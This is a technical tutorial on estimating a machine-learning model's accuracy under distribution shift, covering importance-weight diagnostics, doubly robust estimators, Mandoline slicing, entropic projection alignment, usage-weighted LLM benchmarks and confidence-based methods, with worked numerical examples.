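An estimate with infinite variance can still be useful. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, the number of examples required is about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the application from development. This divergence averages the logarithm of the weights, so rare, very large weights affect it less than they affect the variance. For a bell curve whose variance doubles, exp(D) is only 1.2, and a moderate sample will usually give a reasonable estimate. For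 the example with standard deviations of 1 and 10, it is about 3 × 10²⁰. With the shift of 0.5 in each feature, it is 12 for 20 features and about 270,000 for 100. These are thresholds for getting a usable estimate, and greater accuracy can take many more examples. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that part of the error guarantee shrinks only as n^(−1/4) beyond the threshold, so halving that part takes 16 times as many examples.

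### Checking the weights

A developer can check the weights on held-out inputs before using them.

The first things to check are the mean and maximum of the weights. A mean well below one can reveal missing overlap, as in the snow example, or a penalty that has shrunk the weights. Some methods force the mean to be one, which hides both problems. The maximum shows how much a single example can move the estimate, but it does not account for larger weights missing from the sample.

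The largest weights can give some warning that importance weighting will fail. In *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights (about 95 of them in a sample of 1,000). Its shape parameter, k, measures how slowly the tail falls away. Below 0.5 the weights have finite variance, and above 0.7 Vehtari and colleagues advise warning that the estimate is probably unstable. They developed the method for simulations in which the ratios are known. When the ratio is fitted instead, one that is too smooth could pass this check because it has missed the extreme weights.

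The next check is the effective sample size, which shows whether a few examples dominate. It depends only on the weights, so it can't show whether they are correct or whether the model's errors are concentrated among the heavily weighted examples.

The developer should then test how well a classifier can tell the two datasets apart. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if the probability that an input came from the application always lies between η and 1 − η, no classifier can have accuracy above 1 − η. With samples of equal size and nine tenths of the application photos taken at night, the weights are 1/9 and 9, η is 0.1, and the best possible accuracy is 90%, which matches the bound. Accuracy close to 100% means that overlap is missing or very weak. It doesn't show whether the lack of overlap matters, since the classifier may be using a feature unrelated to the model's errors, such as a camera's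 file-naming scheme. Accuracy near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier could have found a difference.

Finally, each feature's average in the weighted development data should match its average in the application data. If half the application photos were taken at night but only 30% of the weighted development photos were, the weights have not corrected the shift. This check can miss differences in combinations of features and in features that nobody recorded.

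None of these checks can detect concept shift, because none of them uses labels from the application.

### Repairs that change the weights

Self-normalising, or dividing by the total weight, introduces a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It can't repair weak overlap. Cortes and colleagues note that if the two datasets are far enough apart, almost every weight in the sample is close to zero, and the largest one dominates after normalising.

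Clipping sets a maximum weight, which reduces the variance but moves the estimate back towards the development score. The table shows the results of clipping and then self-normalising the weights in the photo example, where nine tenths of the photos are taken at night and the correct accuracy is 72.5%. The total error combines the bias with the standard error.

| Maximum weight | Estimated accuracy | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) | Effective sample size |
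|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 123 |
| 5 | 74.2% | 3.8 | 4.2 | 143 |
| 3 | 76.3% | 3.4 | 5.1 | 176 |
| 1 | 82.5% | 2.3 | 10.3 | 360 |

The effective sample size improves as the estimate gets worse, so a developer shouldn't use it to choose the maximum weight. Clipping doesn't help here because the large weights are correct. It also didn't help in a simulation by Cortes and colleagues, where it made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of weights, and then made the results worse. They expect clipping to help more when large weights come from estimation errors.

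A cautious rule, which Vehtari and colleagues attribute to Ionides, caps weights at √n times the average weight. For 1,000 examples, the cap would be about 32 times the average, which would leave the photo weights unchanged. The rule guarantees finite variance but still makes the largest weights too small. Vehtari and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing the largest weights with values spread along the fitted Pareto curve, instead of setting them all to the same maximum.

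Relative density ratios limit the weights more smoothly, to at most 1/α, where α is again the application's share of the mixture. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011) estimates these ratios by solving one set of linear equations, as in uLSIF. In the paper's simulations, the estimates tended to improve as α increased, because the ratio became smoother. But using the relative ratios directly as weights biases the estimate of application performance. For the same photos, the estimated accuracy is 74.5% with α = 0.1 and 82.5% with α = 0.5.

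### Repairs that change the question

Dropping a feature can restore overlap between the development and application data. Chen and colleagues give an example in which one feature always lies between 0 and 1 in development and between −1 and 0 in the application. Every development example then has a weight of zero, so the estimated accuracy is also zero. If the feature doesn't affect the model's errors, weighting on the other features gives the correct accuracy. In the 20-feature example, a developer who knew that only five features mattered could raise the effective sample size from 7 to 287.

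The features to keep are those associated with the size of the model's errors, which *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) calls "prediction error modifiers". Dropping one whose distribution has shifted can bias the estimate. Adding features makes the covariate shift assumption more plausible but overlap harder to achieve. Weighting on a few chosen slices is a systematic way to make this trade-off.

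When the development data contains no examples of a relevant part of the application, the developer can restrict the claim to the parts it does cover. In the snow example, the developer would report 82.5% for ordinary photos, state that these make up 80% of the application, and give a range of 66% to 86% for the whole. This avoids guessing about the snow photos, but leaves the developer without a single figure for performance in the application.

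### The doubly robust estimator

A developer can also predict the model's loss on each application input. Using the labelled development data, the developer fits a function g(x) that estimates the model's average loss on inputs like x. Under covariate shift, the average of the correct g over the application is the application loss. An imperfect g leaves an error, but the development labels show how far its predictions are off, and importance weights can carry that correction over to the application:

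estimate = (1/m) Σ g(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ) (Lᵢ − g(xᵢ))

The application inputs x′ⱼ need no labels. The residual for each development example is the difference between its measured loss Lᵢ and its predicted loss.

This estimator is "doubly robust" because it is right in large samples if either g or r is right. If g is right, the residuals average zero for every kind of input, so the correction averages zero whatever the weights. To see what happens when r is right, rearrange the formula:

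estimate = (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ) Lᵢ + [(1/m) Σ g(x′ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ) g(xᵢ)]

If the weights are right, both averages in the brackets estimate the mean of g over the application, so they cancel and leave the ordinary weighted loss. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Kato, Uehara and Yasui, 2020) uses this argument for the related problem of estimating how well a new decision rule would do in a different population.

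If both are wrong, their errors multiply. Writing r* and g* for the correct functions:

bias = average over P of (r*(x) − r(x)) × (g(x) − g*(x))

When nine tenths of the photos are taken at night, the true error rate is 27.5%. If g gives night photos an error rate of 20% instead of 30%, the average of g alone is 18.5%, which is 9 points too low. If the weights are 6 for night photos and 0.444 for day photos, instead of 9 and 0.111, weighting alone gives 20%, which is 7.5 points too low. With both mistakes, the doubly robust estimate is 24.5%, which is 3 points too low. Because its bias depends on the product of the errors in r and g, each can improve fairly slowly with more data. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), and both r and g are cross-fitted, the bias shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and becomes negligible beside the sampling error.

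The doubly robust estimator doesn't remove the cost of weak overlap. Kato, Uehara and Yasui derive the smallest variance attainable in large samples, which for a fixed model's loss is:

(1/n) × average over P of r*(x)² × variance of L given x + (1/m) × variance over Q of g*(x)

The squared weights still contribute to the variance. With 500 application photos, the standard error in the example is still about 4.1 points, because the time of day doesn't predict which night photos the model will get wrong. A feature that did, such as blur, could reduce the standard error. Where there is no overlap, as with snow, there are no residuals to correct g, so the estimate depends on how well g extrapolates.

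Prediction-powered inference has a similar form but takes its residuals from labelled application data.

### When only some development cases have labels

Development labels are often missing for a reason. A lender learns whether people repay only if it approved their loans, and a hospital has test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. If doctors mostly test patients who look ill, a model's accuracy on tested patients may say little about the rest. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the doubly robust estimator to such "selective labels". Let dᵢ be 1 if development case i has a label and 0 otherwise, and let e(x) be the probability that a case with features x has one. Their estimator is equivalent to:

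estimate = (1/m) Σ g(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ r(xᵢ) × (dᵢ/e(xᵢ)) × (Lᵢ − g(xᵢ))

Only labelled cases contribute residuals. Dividing each residual by e(x), the probability that the case is labelled, makes it also represent similar cases without labels. This weight multiplies the density ratio, so a case with a density ratio of 9 and a 20% chance of being labelled counts 45 times. Selective labelling therefore makes weak overlap worse.

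The method needs four assumptions:

1. Among development cases with the same features, whether a case has a label is unrelated to its outcome.
2. The relation of outcome to features is the same in the application (covariate shift).
3. Every kind of development case has at least some minimum chance of a label.
4. The density ratio has an upper limit.

The developer can partly test the minimum chance of a label, but the available data can't confirm the first two assumptions.

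Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 US intensive-care admissions. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its average absolute error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In one experiment they kept the real patients' features but simulated the outcomes and the choice of whom to label, so they knew the true error. About 30% of development patients had labels.

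Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Morrison and colleagues' estimator, which corrects only for covariate shift, overestimated the error, and did so more when labelling depended more on patients' features. An estimator that corrected only for selective labels was nearly unbiased at a comparison hospital without a shift, but biased at the others. Multiplying the two weights without g also gave substantial bias. Their estimator's advantage in total error was less consistent. At two hospitals, one of the single-correction methods did about as well, and at the third the uncertainty was too large to rank the methods. The simulation was also designed to satisfy the assumption about labelling.

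When the researchers broke the assumptions in further simulations, the estimator still performed fairly well with scarce labels and large density ratios. But every method became increasingly biased when a hidden factor affected both labelling and outcomes, or when the relationship between features and outcome changed.

They also used real test results for four conditions, including signs of heart damage and low blood oxygen. For a marker of cardiac stress, the unadjusted error at the original hospital was well below their estimates for two other hospitals. Nobody knows which figures were closer to the truth, because the untested patients have no results. The assumption about labelling is also doubtful, because the features covered only demographics, admission details and unit type, while doctors order heart tests largely because of symptoms. Testing a small random sample of patients at the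 original hospital would show how much those unrecorded symptoms matter.

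## Weighting on a few chosen properties: Mandoline and moment matching

Developers often know some of the ways an application's data will differ from their own. A company selling road cameras to a northern city can expect more night photos, and a hospital can find out whether its patients are older than those in the vendor's study. Methods that compare the inputs in full don't use this knowledge. With these methods, irrelevant differences can eliminate the overlap between the development data and the application's data, and many small differences can together put nearly all the weight on a few examples.

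With Mandoline, the developer names the properties that have probably shifted and weights the development data on those alone. Chen and colleagues took the idea partly from polling, where analysts adjust a survey for a few characteristics of the respondents.

### Slicing functions

For each property, the developer writes a slicing function, a short rule that returns 1 if an example has the property and −1 if it doesn't. It can also return 0 when the result is unclear. For a model that classifies the sentiment of a text, Chen and colleagues suggest searching for "not" or "n't" to find negation, and for "love" or "adore" to find strong feeling. Such rules make mistakes. For example, the second would label "He does not love scones" as strong feeling.

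Mandoline divides everything about an input into four groups:

| Group | Affects the model's errors | Shifts | Example for road photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, modelled | Yes | Yes | Night, which has a slicing function |
| h, hidden | Yes | Yes | Fog, which the developer overlooked |
| a, irrelevant | No | Yes | The camera's file-naming scheme |
| b, unshifted | Possibly | No | Trucks in the picture |

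Under covariate shift, weights based on g and h together give the correct application performance, because the irrelevant properties don't affect the errors and the unshifted ones have the same distribution in both datasets given the others. Overlap then matters only for the properties used in the weights. If h is empty, the slices in g are enough.

Chen and colleagues simulated data with one relevant property and one irrelevant feature. Every application example had the irrelevant feature, but few development examples did. As that feature became rarer in the development data, weights from a classifier that used both gave a worse estimate than ignoring the shift. Weighting on the relevant property alone removed 99% of the error. The simulation assumes that the developer knows which property matters, which is seldom so clear in real applications.

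### The algorithm

1. Split the labelled development data into two parts.
2. Apply the slicing functions to both parts and to the application inputs.
3. Fit a density ratio on the slices, using the first part and the application inputs.
4. Correct for slicing functions that make mistakes, if their error rates are known.
5. Weight the model's results on the second part and average them.

The ratio in step 3 is log-linear:

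w(g) = exp(δ·φ(g)) / average over P of exp(δ·φ(g))

Here φ(g) lists the slice values, plus the products of any pairs that the developer considers related, and δ is a list of coefficients. The fit uses KLIEP, which for this form of ratio means maximising:

average over Q of δ·φ(g) − log [average over P of exp(δ·φ(g))]

Without the pairs, the effects of the properties on the weight multiply. If night alone gives a weight of 5 and rain alone gives a weight of 2, a rainy night photo gets a weight of 10.

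A simpler option is to divide the frequency of each combination of slices in the application by its frequency in development, but eight slices have 256 combinations, many of them rare. Suppose the slices are independent and each covers 70% of the application. Of 500 application examples, about 29 will belong to all eight slices. Counting them estimates that combination's share with a typical relative error of 18%, while multiplying the eight separate shares gives an error of about 8%. The log-linear ratio has the same advantage, provided the developer includes the pairs of slices that are related.

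For step 4, the developer supplies two small tables for each slicing function, one for each dataset. Each table gives the probability that an example has the property when the function returns 1 and when it returns −1. The fit averages over the example having and not having the property, and the example's weight is the average of the weights it would get in those two cases.

This correction doesn't always help. Suppose a detector flags 90% of night photos and 5% of day photos, and the model's errors depend only on whether it is night. Half the application photos are again night photos, compared with 10% in development, and the true accuracy in the application is 82.5%. In development, two thirds of the flagged photos are night photos, so the corrected weight of a flagged photo is ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 0.556, or 3.52. Dividing the share of flagged photos in the application, 47.5%, by the share in development,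 13.5%, also gives 3.52. Either way, the estimated accuracy is 86.9%, because flagged day photos receive some of the weight meant for night photos. A better detector would help more than the correction does here. With a single slice, the correction changes the weights only if the detector's error rates differ between the two datasets.

### The error bound

Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the estimation error is at most the sum of three terms.

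The first term measures hidden shift:

Σ over g of q(g) × Σ over h of |q(h|g) − p(h|g)|

It compares how common each hidden property is, within each slice, in the application and in development. More data can't reduce it.

The second term covers errors in the noise correction. It is the sum of the relative errors in the developer's probability tables, multiplied by the largest slice weight and by a factor that grows with those errors. If the largest weight is 5 and the probabilities for one slice are up to 10% off in both datasets, this term alone exceeds 100 percentage points. The bound has no term for the problem in the detector example, where the probabilities were exactly right.

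The third term, sampling error, grows with the largest fitted weight and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled development examples. Weights on raw inputs can be infinite, but these weights can't be, because the slices form a limited number of combinations.

Hidden shift, such as a change in how often night photos have fog, can make the estimate wrong. In development, 20% of night photos have fog. The model is right on 75% of the clear night photos and 50% of the foggy ones, which gives the same 70% night accuracy as before. In the application, 60% of night photos have fog, so night accuracy falls to 60%. With half the photos taken at night, application accuracy is 77.5%, but weighting on night alone gives an estimate of 82.5% because it still uses the 70% night accuracy from development.

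The five-point error is the share of night photos (0.5) times the rise in fog among them (0.4) times the loss of accuracy in fog (25 points). If any of these were zero, the developer could safely ignore fog. The first term of the bound is 40 points here because it allows for any difference in accuracy between fog and clear air, so it is more useful for showing what the error depends on than as a margin to report.

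With a slice for fog, the weights become 0.556 for day photos, 2.5 for clear nights and 15 for foggy nights, and the estimate is 77.5%. But because the development set has only 20 foggy night photos, the effective sample size falls from 360 to about 190, and the standard error rises from 2.3 to 3.5 points. Removing a five-point bias is worth this loss of precision, but a further slice with little effect on accuracy would only add noise.

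### Tests on images and text

Chen and colleagues compared Mandoline with the unadjusted development accuracy and with three methods that estimate weights from a neural network's features. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points, and also the largest error for the last task.

| Task | Unadjusted | Classifier | Kernel mean matching | uLSIF | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
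| CelebA, smaller network | 1.96 | 0.47 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, larger network | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| CivilComments | 1.62 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI, average | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| SNLI to MNLI, largest | 15.6 | 17.9 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 5.9 |

CelebA contains photos of celebrities, which the networks classified as male or female. The researchers divided the photos so that 1% were blurry in development and 30% in the application. The larger network was right on 97.5% of sharp photos and 91% of blurry ones. Mandoline used a single slice, the dataset's own "blurry" tag. With one slice, it weights blurry and sharp photos by their frequency in the application divided by their frequency in development. Because blurriness was also the only thing the researchers changed, the test measures how well Mandoline works when the developer knows exactly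 what shifted.

For CivilComments, a toxic comment detection task, they changed how often comments mentioned each of eight identities. The classifier did better here, with an error of 0.03 points compared with 0.12 for Mandoline. (One passage in the paper gives Mandoline's error as 0.16, but the results for the three test sets average 0.12.) The network's features evidently held enough information about the identities for the classifier to work. Plain frequency ratios on the slices had an error of about 0.09, so the log-linear form did not help on this task either.

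The researchers then replaced the identity tags with keyword rules, such as looking for "man", "men" or "male". The rules agreed well with the tags (average F1 score of 0.9), and the estimation error was 0.10 points. Mandoline ran without noise correction for both the tags and the rules. The correction improved estimates in a simulation where the researchers supplied the right probabilities.

SNLI and MNLI were a harder test because nobody had designed the shift. In both datasets, a model is given two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI has one genre of text, while MNLI has several. The researchers defined nine slices using only the model's outputs. Three grouped examples by the model's answer, and six by the entropy of its probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one answer has probability 1 and highest when all the answers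 are equally likely.

They applied these slices to eight publicly available models, some of which did better on MNLI than on SNLI. Mandoline adjusted the estimate in the right direction for seven of the eight, but by too little for six of those seven. One model's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 73.9% on the new texts, and Mandoline's estimate of 79.9% would have shown a developer most of that drop.

The estimates were only partly useful for choosing between models. When the researchers merged "contradicts" and "neither" into one answer, Mandoline ranked the models correctly except that it reversed the order of the best three. When they kept all three answers separate, it ranked the worst model fourth.

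The improvement depends on the weighting method as well as the slices. On the same nine slices, plain frequency ratios and kernel mean matching had the same largest error as Mandoline, 5.9 points, but the largest error was 15.7 points for a classifier and 18.9 for uLSIF. A developer with only a few combinations of slices can easily check the fitted weights against frequency ratios.

In the last of these language tests, the application was HANS, a dataset built to catch models that assume a sentence follows from another because it reuses the same words. In SNLI, only 1.7% of the examples with such overlapping words have an answer other than "implies". In HANS, half do. To provide some overlap, the researchers moved 1% of HANS, or 300 labelled examples, into the development data. They then added slices step by step:

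| Slices | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Overlapping words | 16.9 |
| + signs of contradiction | 11.8 |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 |
| + entropy of the model's probabilities | 5.9 |
| + a classifier's guess at which dataset the example came from | 0.6 |

The last step is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier separated the 300 HANS examples perfectly from the SNLI ones. Weighting on its output therefore amounts to measuring accuracy on 300 labelled examples from the application, which a developer could do directly. The classifier on its own gave an error of 1.2 points. A sample of this size typically has a standard error of 2 or 3 points, so an error of 0.6 is probably partly luck. The drop from 16.9 to 5.9 is better evidence of what slices can achieve, but the researchers knew the true accuracy. A developer would not, and so would not know when to stop adding slices.

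Chen and colleagues also used the prediction and entropy slices, without tuning, on three models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. The average estimation errors were 0.2 points for Amazon reviews, 3.8 for Yelp reviews, 3.1 for film reviews rewritten to change their sentiment, and 4.7 for Twitter posts, where accuracy fell by up to 23 points.

### Matching averages with the least change

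Entropic projection alignment (EPA), which Amoukou and colleagues designed for tables of records, begins with a list of features Φ(x) and their averages μ in the application. It looks for weights that give the development data the same averages while changing that data as little as possible. With n development examples and weights λᵢ that add up to one, the problem is:

minimise Σ λᵢ log(nλᵢ), subject to Σ λᵢ Φ(xᵢ) = μ

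The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights. At the minimum, the logarithm of each weight must be a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, so the weights are exponential:

λᵢ = exp(ξ·Φ(xᵢ)) / Σ exp(ξ·Φ(xⱼ))

Only the coefficients ξ remain to be found, one for each feature. They minimise:

log [(1/n) Σ exp(ξ·Φ(xᵢ))] − ξ·μ

In the photo example, let Φ be 1 for night photos and 0 for day photos, and let its average in the application be 0.5. Each night photo then counts exp(ξ) times as much as a day photo. To match the average of 0.5, the 100 night photos must carry the same total weight as the 900 day photos, so exp(ξ) must be 9. The density-ratio weights of 5 and 0.556 have the same 9 to 1 ratio, so the estimate is again 82.5%.

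The two methods agree because EPA's objective is Mandoline's with the sign reversed. With the same features and no noise correction, they fit the same weights. They differ in where the features come from. EPA divides every column of the table, and the model's own score, into ten bins and matches the share of examples in each bin, so the developer doesn't have to guess what shifted.

Statisticians use a similar method to combine studies. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) describes entropy balancing, which Hainmueller introduced in 2012 and which reweights patients from an outside study so that chosen averages match those of the current study. The paper warns that matching may not be enough in Alzheimer's studies, where the relation between patient characteristics and outcomes can differ from one study to another.

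Sometimes no weights can match the averages, for example when the application's patients have an average age of 70 and nobody in the development data is over 65. EPA then uses the nearest achievable average as its target. A developer should treat this as a sign of missing overlap and say so when reporting the estimate.

### When matching averages is enough

Matched averages can give the right answer even when the weights differ from the true density ratio. Suppose covariate shift holds, and the model's average loss on inputs like x is a constant plus a weighted sum of the matched features:

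g(x) = β₀ + β·Φ(x)

The average of g over the application then depends only on the averages of Φ. Given enough labelled data, any weights that reproduce those averages also reproduce the application loss. In the photo example, this means accuracy must depend only on whether it is night, or anything else it depends on, such as fog, must be equally common within each group after weighting.

Amoukou and colleagues prove a related result for all models in a family at once. If every pattern of disagreement between two models in the family is a weighted sum of the features in Φ, plus a constant, then matching the averages reduces the discrepancy between the datasets to zero. Only the joint error of the best model then remains in the discrepancy bound. For linear models with squared loss, the developer must match the averages of the inputs, their squares and their products. For decision trees, the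 features would have to cover every region a tree could pick out, which is impractical, so EPA uses bins as an approximation.

Their counterexample has a single input. After weighting, half the development values are −1 and half are 1, while half the application values are −2 and half are 2. Both averages are zero, so they match exactly. Suppose one model predicts "yes" above −1.5 and another predicts "yes" above 1.5. They disagree on every development value but agree on every application value, so the discrepancy is as large as possible. A model that was right at −1 and 1 but wrong at −2 and 2 would have an estimated accuracy of 100% and a true accuracy of zero. Trying to match the average square as well would have revealed the problem, because no weights on −1 and 1 can produce an average square of 4.

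Bins catch this kind of difference, but they can miss changes in how features combine. Suppose half the photos in each dataset were taken at night and half show rain, but the rain falls mostly by day in development and mostly at night in the application. The shares of night photos and rainy photos already match, so the weights stay equal even if the model does badly on rainy nights. A developer who suspects this can add a feature for rainy nights. Binning the model's score may also help, since a difficult combination of features can change the score.

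### Tests on tables of records

Amoukou and colleagues tested EPA with models made of decision trees. They created 292 covariate shifts by splitting three datasets (on income, credit and health) by one feature at a time. They used nine tenths of one part as the application data and added the rest to the development data. For the joint shifts, they also set the share of positive labels to 20% in the development data and 50% in the application data. The real shifts were between US states and years in census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

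The table gives the average estimation error, in points, grouped by how much the model's error actually changed. The model's error is the gap between its predicted probability and the label, which was 0 or 1. SEES-C and SEES-D assume that the label and a few features shift together.

| Shift | Change in the model's error | EPA | SEES-C | SEES-D | Classifier | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
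| Covariate | Fell by 7.5 to 14.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Covariate | Fell by up to 7.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Covariate | Rose by up to 10.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 15.8 |
| Covariate | Rose by 10.6 to 21.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 11.1 |
| Joint | Rose by 8.2 to 14.6 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 12.8 | 17.2 |
| Joint | Rose by 14.6 to 20.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Joint | Rose by 20.9 to 27.2 | 3.4 | 12.7 | 14.1 | 20.3 | 22.7 |
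| Joint | Rose by 27.2 to 33.6 | 6.4 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 31.0 |
| Census | Rose by 24.0 to 33.8 | 5.5 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 16.7 | Not run |

The second column also shows the error a developer would make by assuming no change. EPA removed most of this error in the larger shifts, including the census one. SEES-C was slightly better in two rows. Kernel mean matching, which in this experiment matched only the average of each feature, was sometimes worse than no adjustment.

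The researchers also measured how often each method correctly warned that a model would do worse. Under covariate shift, SEES-D detected 79% of the harmful shifts and EPA 77%, but SEES-D also raised false alarms for 18% of the harmless ones, compared with 6% for EPA. On the census data, EPA detected 98% of the harmful shifts, and the other methods detected between 61% and 84%. False alarms were impossible in that test because every shift was harmful.

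EPA's accuracy under joint shift is harder to explain than its accuracy under covariate shift, since the method doesn't use application labels. The binned model score probably helps, because high scores become more common when positive cases do. The results are averages without error bars, because repeating the full evaluation would have taken about a week per method. In a separate test on house prices with a linear model, the classifier's weights gave the better estimate in the group where the model's error fell slightly, and EPA did better in the other three groups.

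EPA took an average of 4.6 seconds to calculate its weights, compared with 448 seconds for SEES-C and 2.4 for the classifier.

### Choosing the slices

Metadata is the best place to start, because time, site, device and language are usually recorded for both datasets and need no detector. If a property isn't recorded, a keyword rule can stand in for it. A developer should read a few dozen examples from each dataset to see how often the rule is wrong, because a rule written for one kind of text may have a different error rate on another.

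As with features, the slices worth keeping are those where the model's accuracy differs, and the developer can find them using the development labels. The developer should then check whether each slice's share of the data has changed. A slice that is common in the application but has only a few development examples needs more labels.

Slices based on the model's predictions and entropy are available for any classifier, but using them assumes that the model is as accurate at a given level of uncertainty as it was in development. For the flu model, weighting on predictions therefore gives the covariate-shift estimate, which is wrong during an outbreak.

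Software can also propose slices. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. One language model briefly described each prompt's topic, and a clustering algorithm grouped the descriptions into 400 topics. Using more topics would have made each one more specific but left fewer prompts in it. A second language model arranged the topics into broader categories, and the researchers moved 13% of the topics by hand to correct errors. Slices made this way group prompts by subject, which may not be what makes them difficult.

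It is worth calculating the estimate with several sets of slices. For the road photos, it is 92.5% with no slices, 82.5% with night and 77.5% with night and fog. A spread this wide means that the result depends heavily on which properties are included, and that other properties of the weather are worth checking. In the HANS test, the estimates moved by at least 11 points on average between the first set of slices and the fourth. Stable estimates are more reassuring, but several sets can agree because they all omit the same hidden property. The developer should choose the sets before seeing the results, because afterwards it will be tempting to keep the one that makes the model look best.

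### Weighting benchmarks by how people use a model

Language-model benchmarks usually give each subject or task a fixed weight, which may have little to do with how often users need it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes replacing these weights with each subject's share of real prompts, estimated from usage logs.

Suppose a model scores 90% on coding, 70% on health questions and 80% on translation, an average of 80%. If 10% of a service's prompts are about coding, 70% about health and 20% about translation, weighting the scores by those shares gives 74%. This is Mandoline with topics as slices, and it has the same weakness. If users' health questions are vaguer than the benchmark's, and therefore harder, 74% is too high.

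The choice of log matters because each log reflects its own users. *Who Defines "Best"?* analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI, probably far more than a general audience would send. Jung and colleagues found that the ranking of models varied between topics, and built a tool that lets users choose topics, weight them and see how the ranking changes. Logs also contain prompts that don't represent ordinary use. More than 1,000 prompts were simple greetings, and 205 asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". A developer should remove such prompts before calculating the shares.

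Public logs also differ from one another. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) matched conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, to a US government list of work tasks. It found relatively less use for education, and more for protective services such as policing, than Anthropic had found in a similar index. A company should use logs from its own service if it has them. Otherwise, it can calculate the score with the weights from each public source and see whether its decision changes.

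Slices can also be groups of users. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) asked 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models in conversation, and weighted the results to match census data. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. Magistral Medium, for example, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Census weights suit a product for the general public, but the developer of an app used mostly by students would need to weight the same comparisons to match its users' ages.

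Some weights are suited to ranking models rather than estimating performance in use. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) weights each benchmark by how well it separates models, how many models have been tested on it and how recent those models are. A benchmark that every leading model passes gets a weight near zero, so these weights would underestimate performance in an application where most of the work is as easy as that benchmark.

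Weighting can't make up for tasks that a benchmark leaves out. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real conversations and found that they concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want broader, more practical knowledge and structured explanations. A developer can give more weight to the few practical questions that exist, although this makes the effective sample small. Someone has to write new questions for the practical needs that the benchmark doesn't cover at all.

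*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) predicts a model's score on a new set of coding prompts by reweighting the model's results on an existing benchmark. It trains one neural network to estimate how probable each prompt is in the old set and another to do so for the new set, then calculates the weights from the two estimates. The developer doesn't have to choose topics or other slices, but the method brings back the problem of dividing one estimated density by another.

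Usage weights also go out of date. Seegmiller and Preum point out in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that prompts can change substantially as a deployed model gains new users and tasks. Recalculating the shares from recent logs takes little effort, since the benchmark scores for each topic stay the same until the model changes.

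## Estimating accuracy from the model's own outputs

Most classifiers output a probability for each class. The highest is the model's confidence, which a developer can calculate for every application input without labels. If average confidence falls from 95% in development to 88% in use, accuracy has probably fallen too. Several methods estimate accuracy from such a drop, and most of them don't need slices or density ratios.

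### Calibration and average confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. With c(x) for the confidence on input x, this means that for every value v:

P(prediction is right | c(x) = v) = v

Developers often improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. They choose this number using labelled development data. The scaling doesn't change which classes the network predicts.

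The simplest estimate is the average confidence over the m application inputs:

estimated accuracy = (1/m) Σ c(x′ⱼ)

With a large sample, the model's average confidence on the application data correctly estimates its accuracy there if the model is calibrated on that data. Calibration on the development data doesn't guarantee this. In the road-photo example with half the photos taken at night, true accuracy is 82.5%, so an average confidence of 88% would overestimate it by 5.5 points.

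Difference of confidences starts from development accuracy and subtracts the fall in confidence:

estimated accuracy = development accuracy − (average confidence in development − average confidence in application)

One method estimates accuracy in use by subtracting the drop in the model's average confidence from its development accuracy. If a model had 92.5% accuracy and 95% average confidence in development, and its average confidence falls to 88% in use, the estimate is 92.5 − 7 = 85.5%. The method assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount in both settings. If accuracy in use is actually 82.5%, overconfidence has grown from 2.5 to 5.5 points, and the estimate is 3 points too high.

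Label shift can break both assumptions. If the flu model is calibrated in development, both methods give the covariate-shift estimate of 77.5% at the new clinic, which is too low in an outbreak.

### Disagreement between two trained copies

A developer who can retrain the model can train a second copy, f′, on the same data with a different random seed:

estimated error = share of application inputs where f(x) ≠ f′(x)

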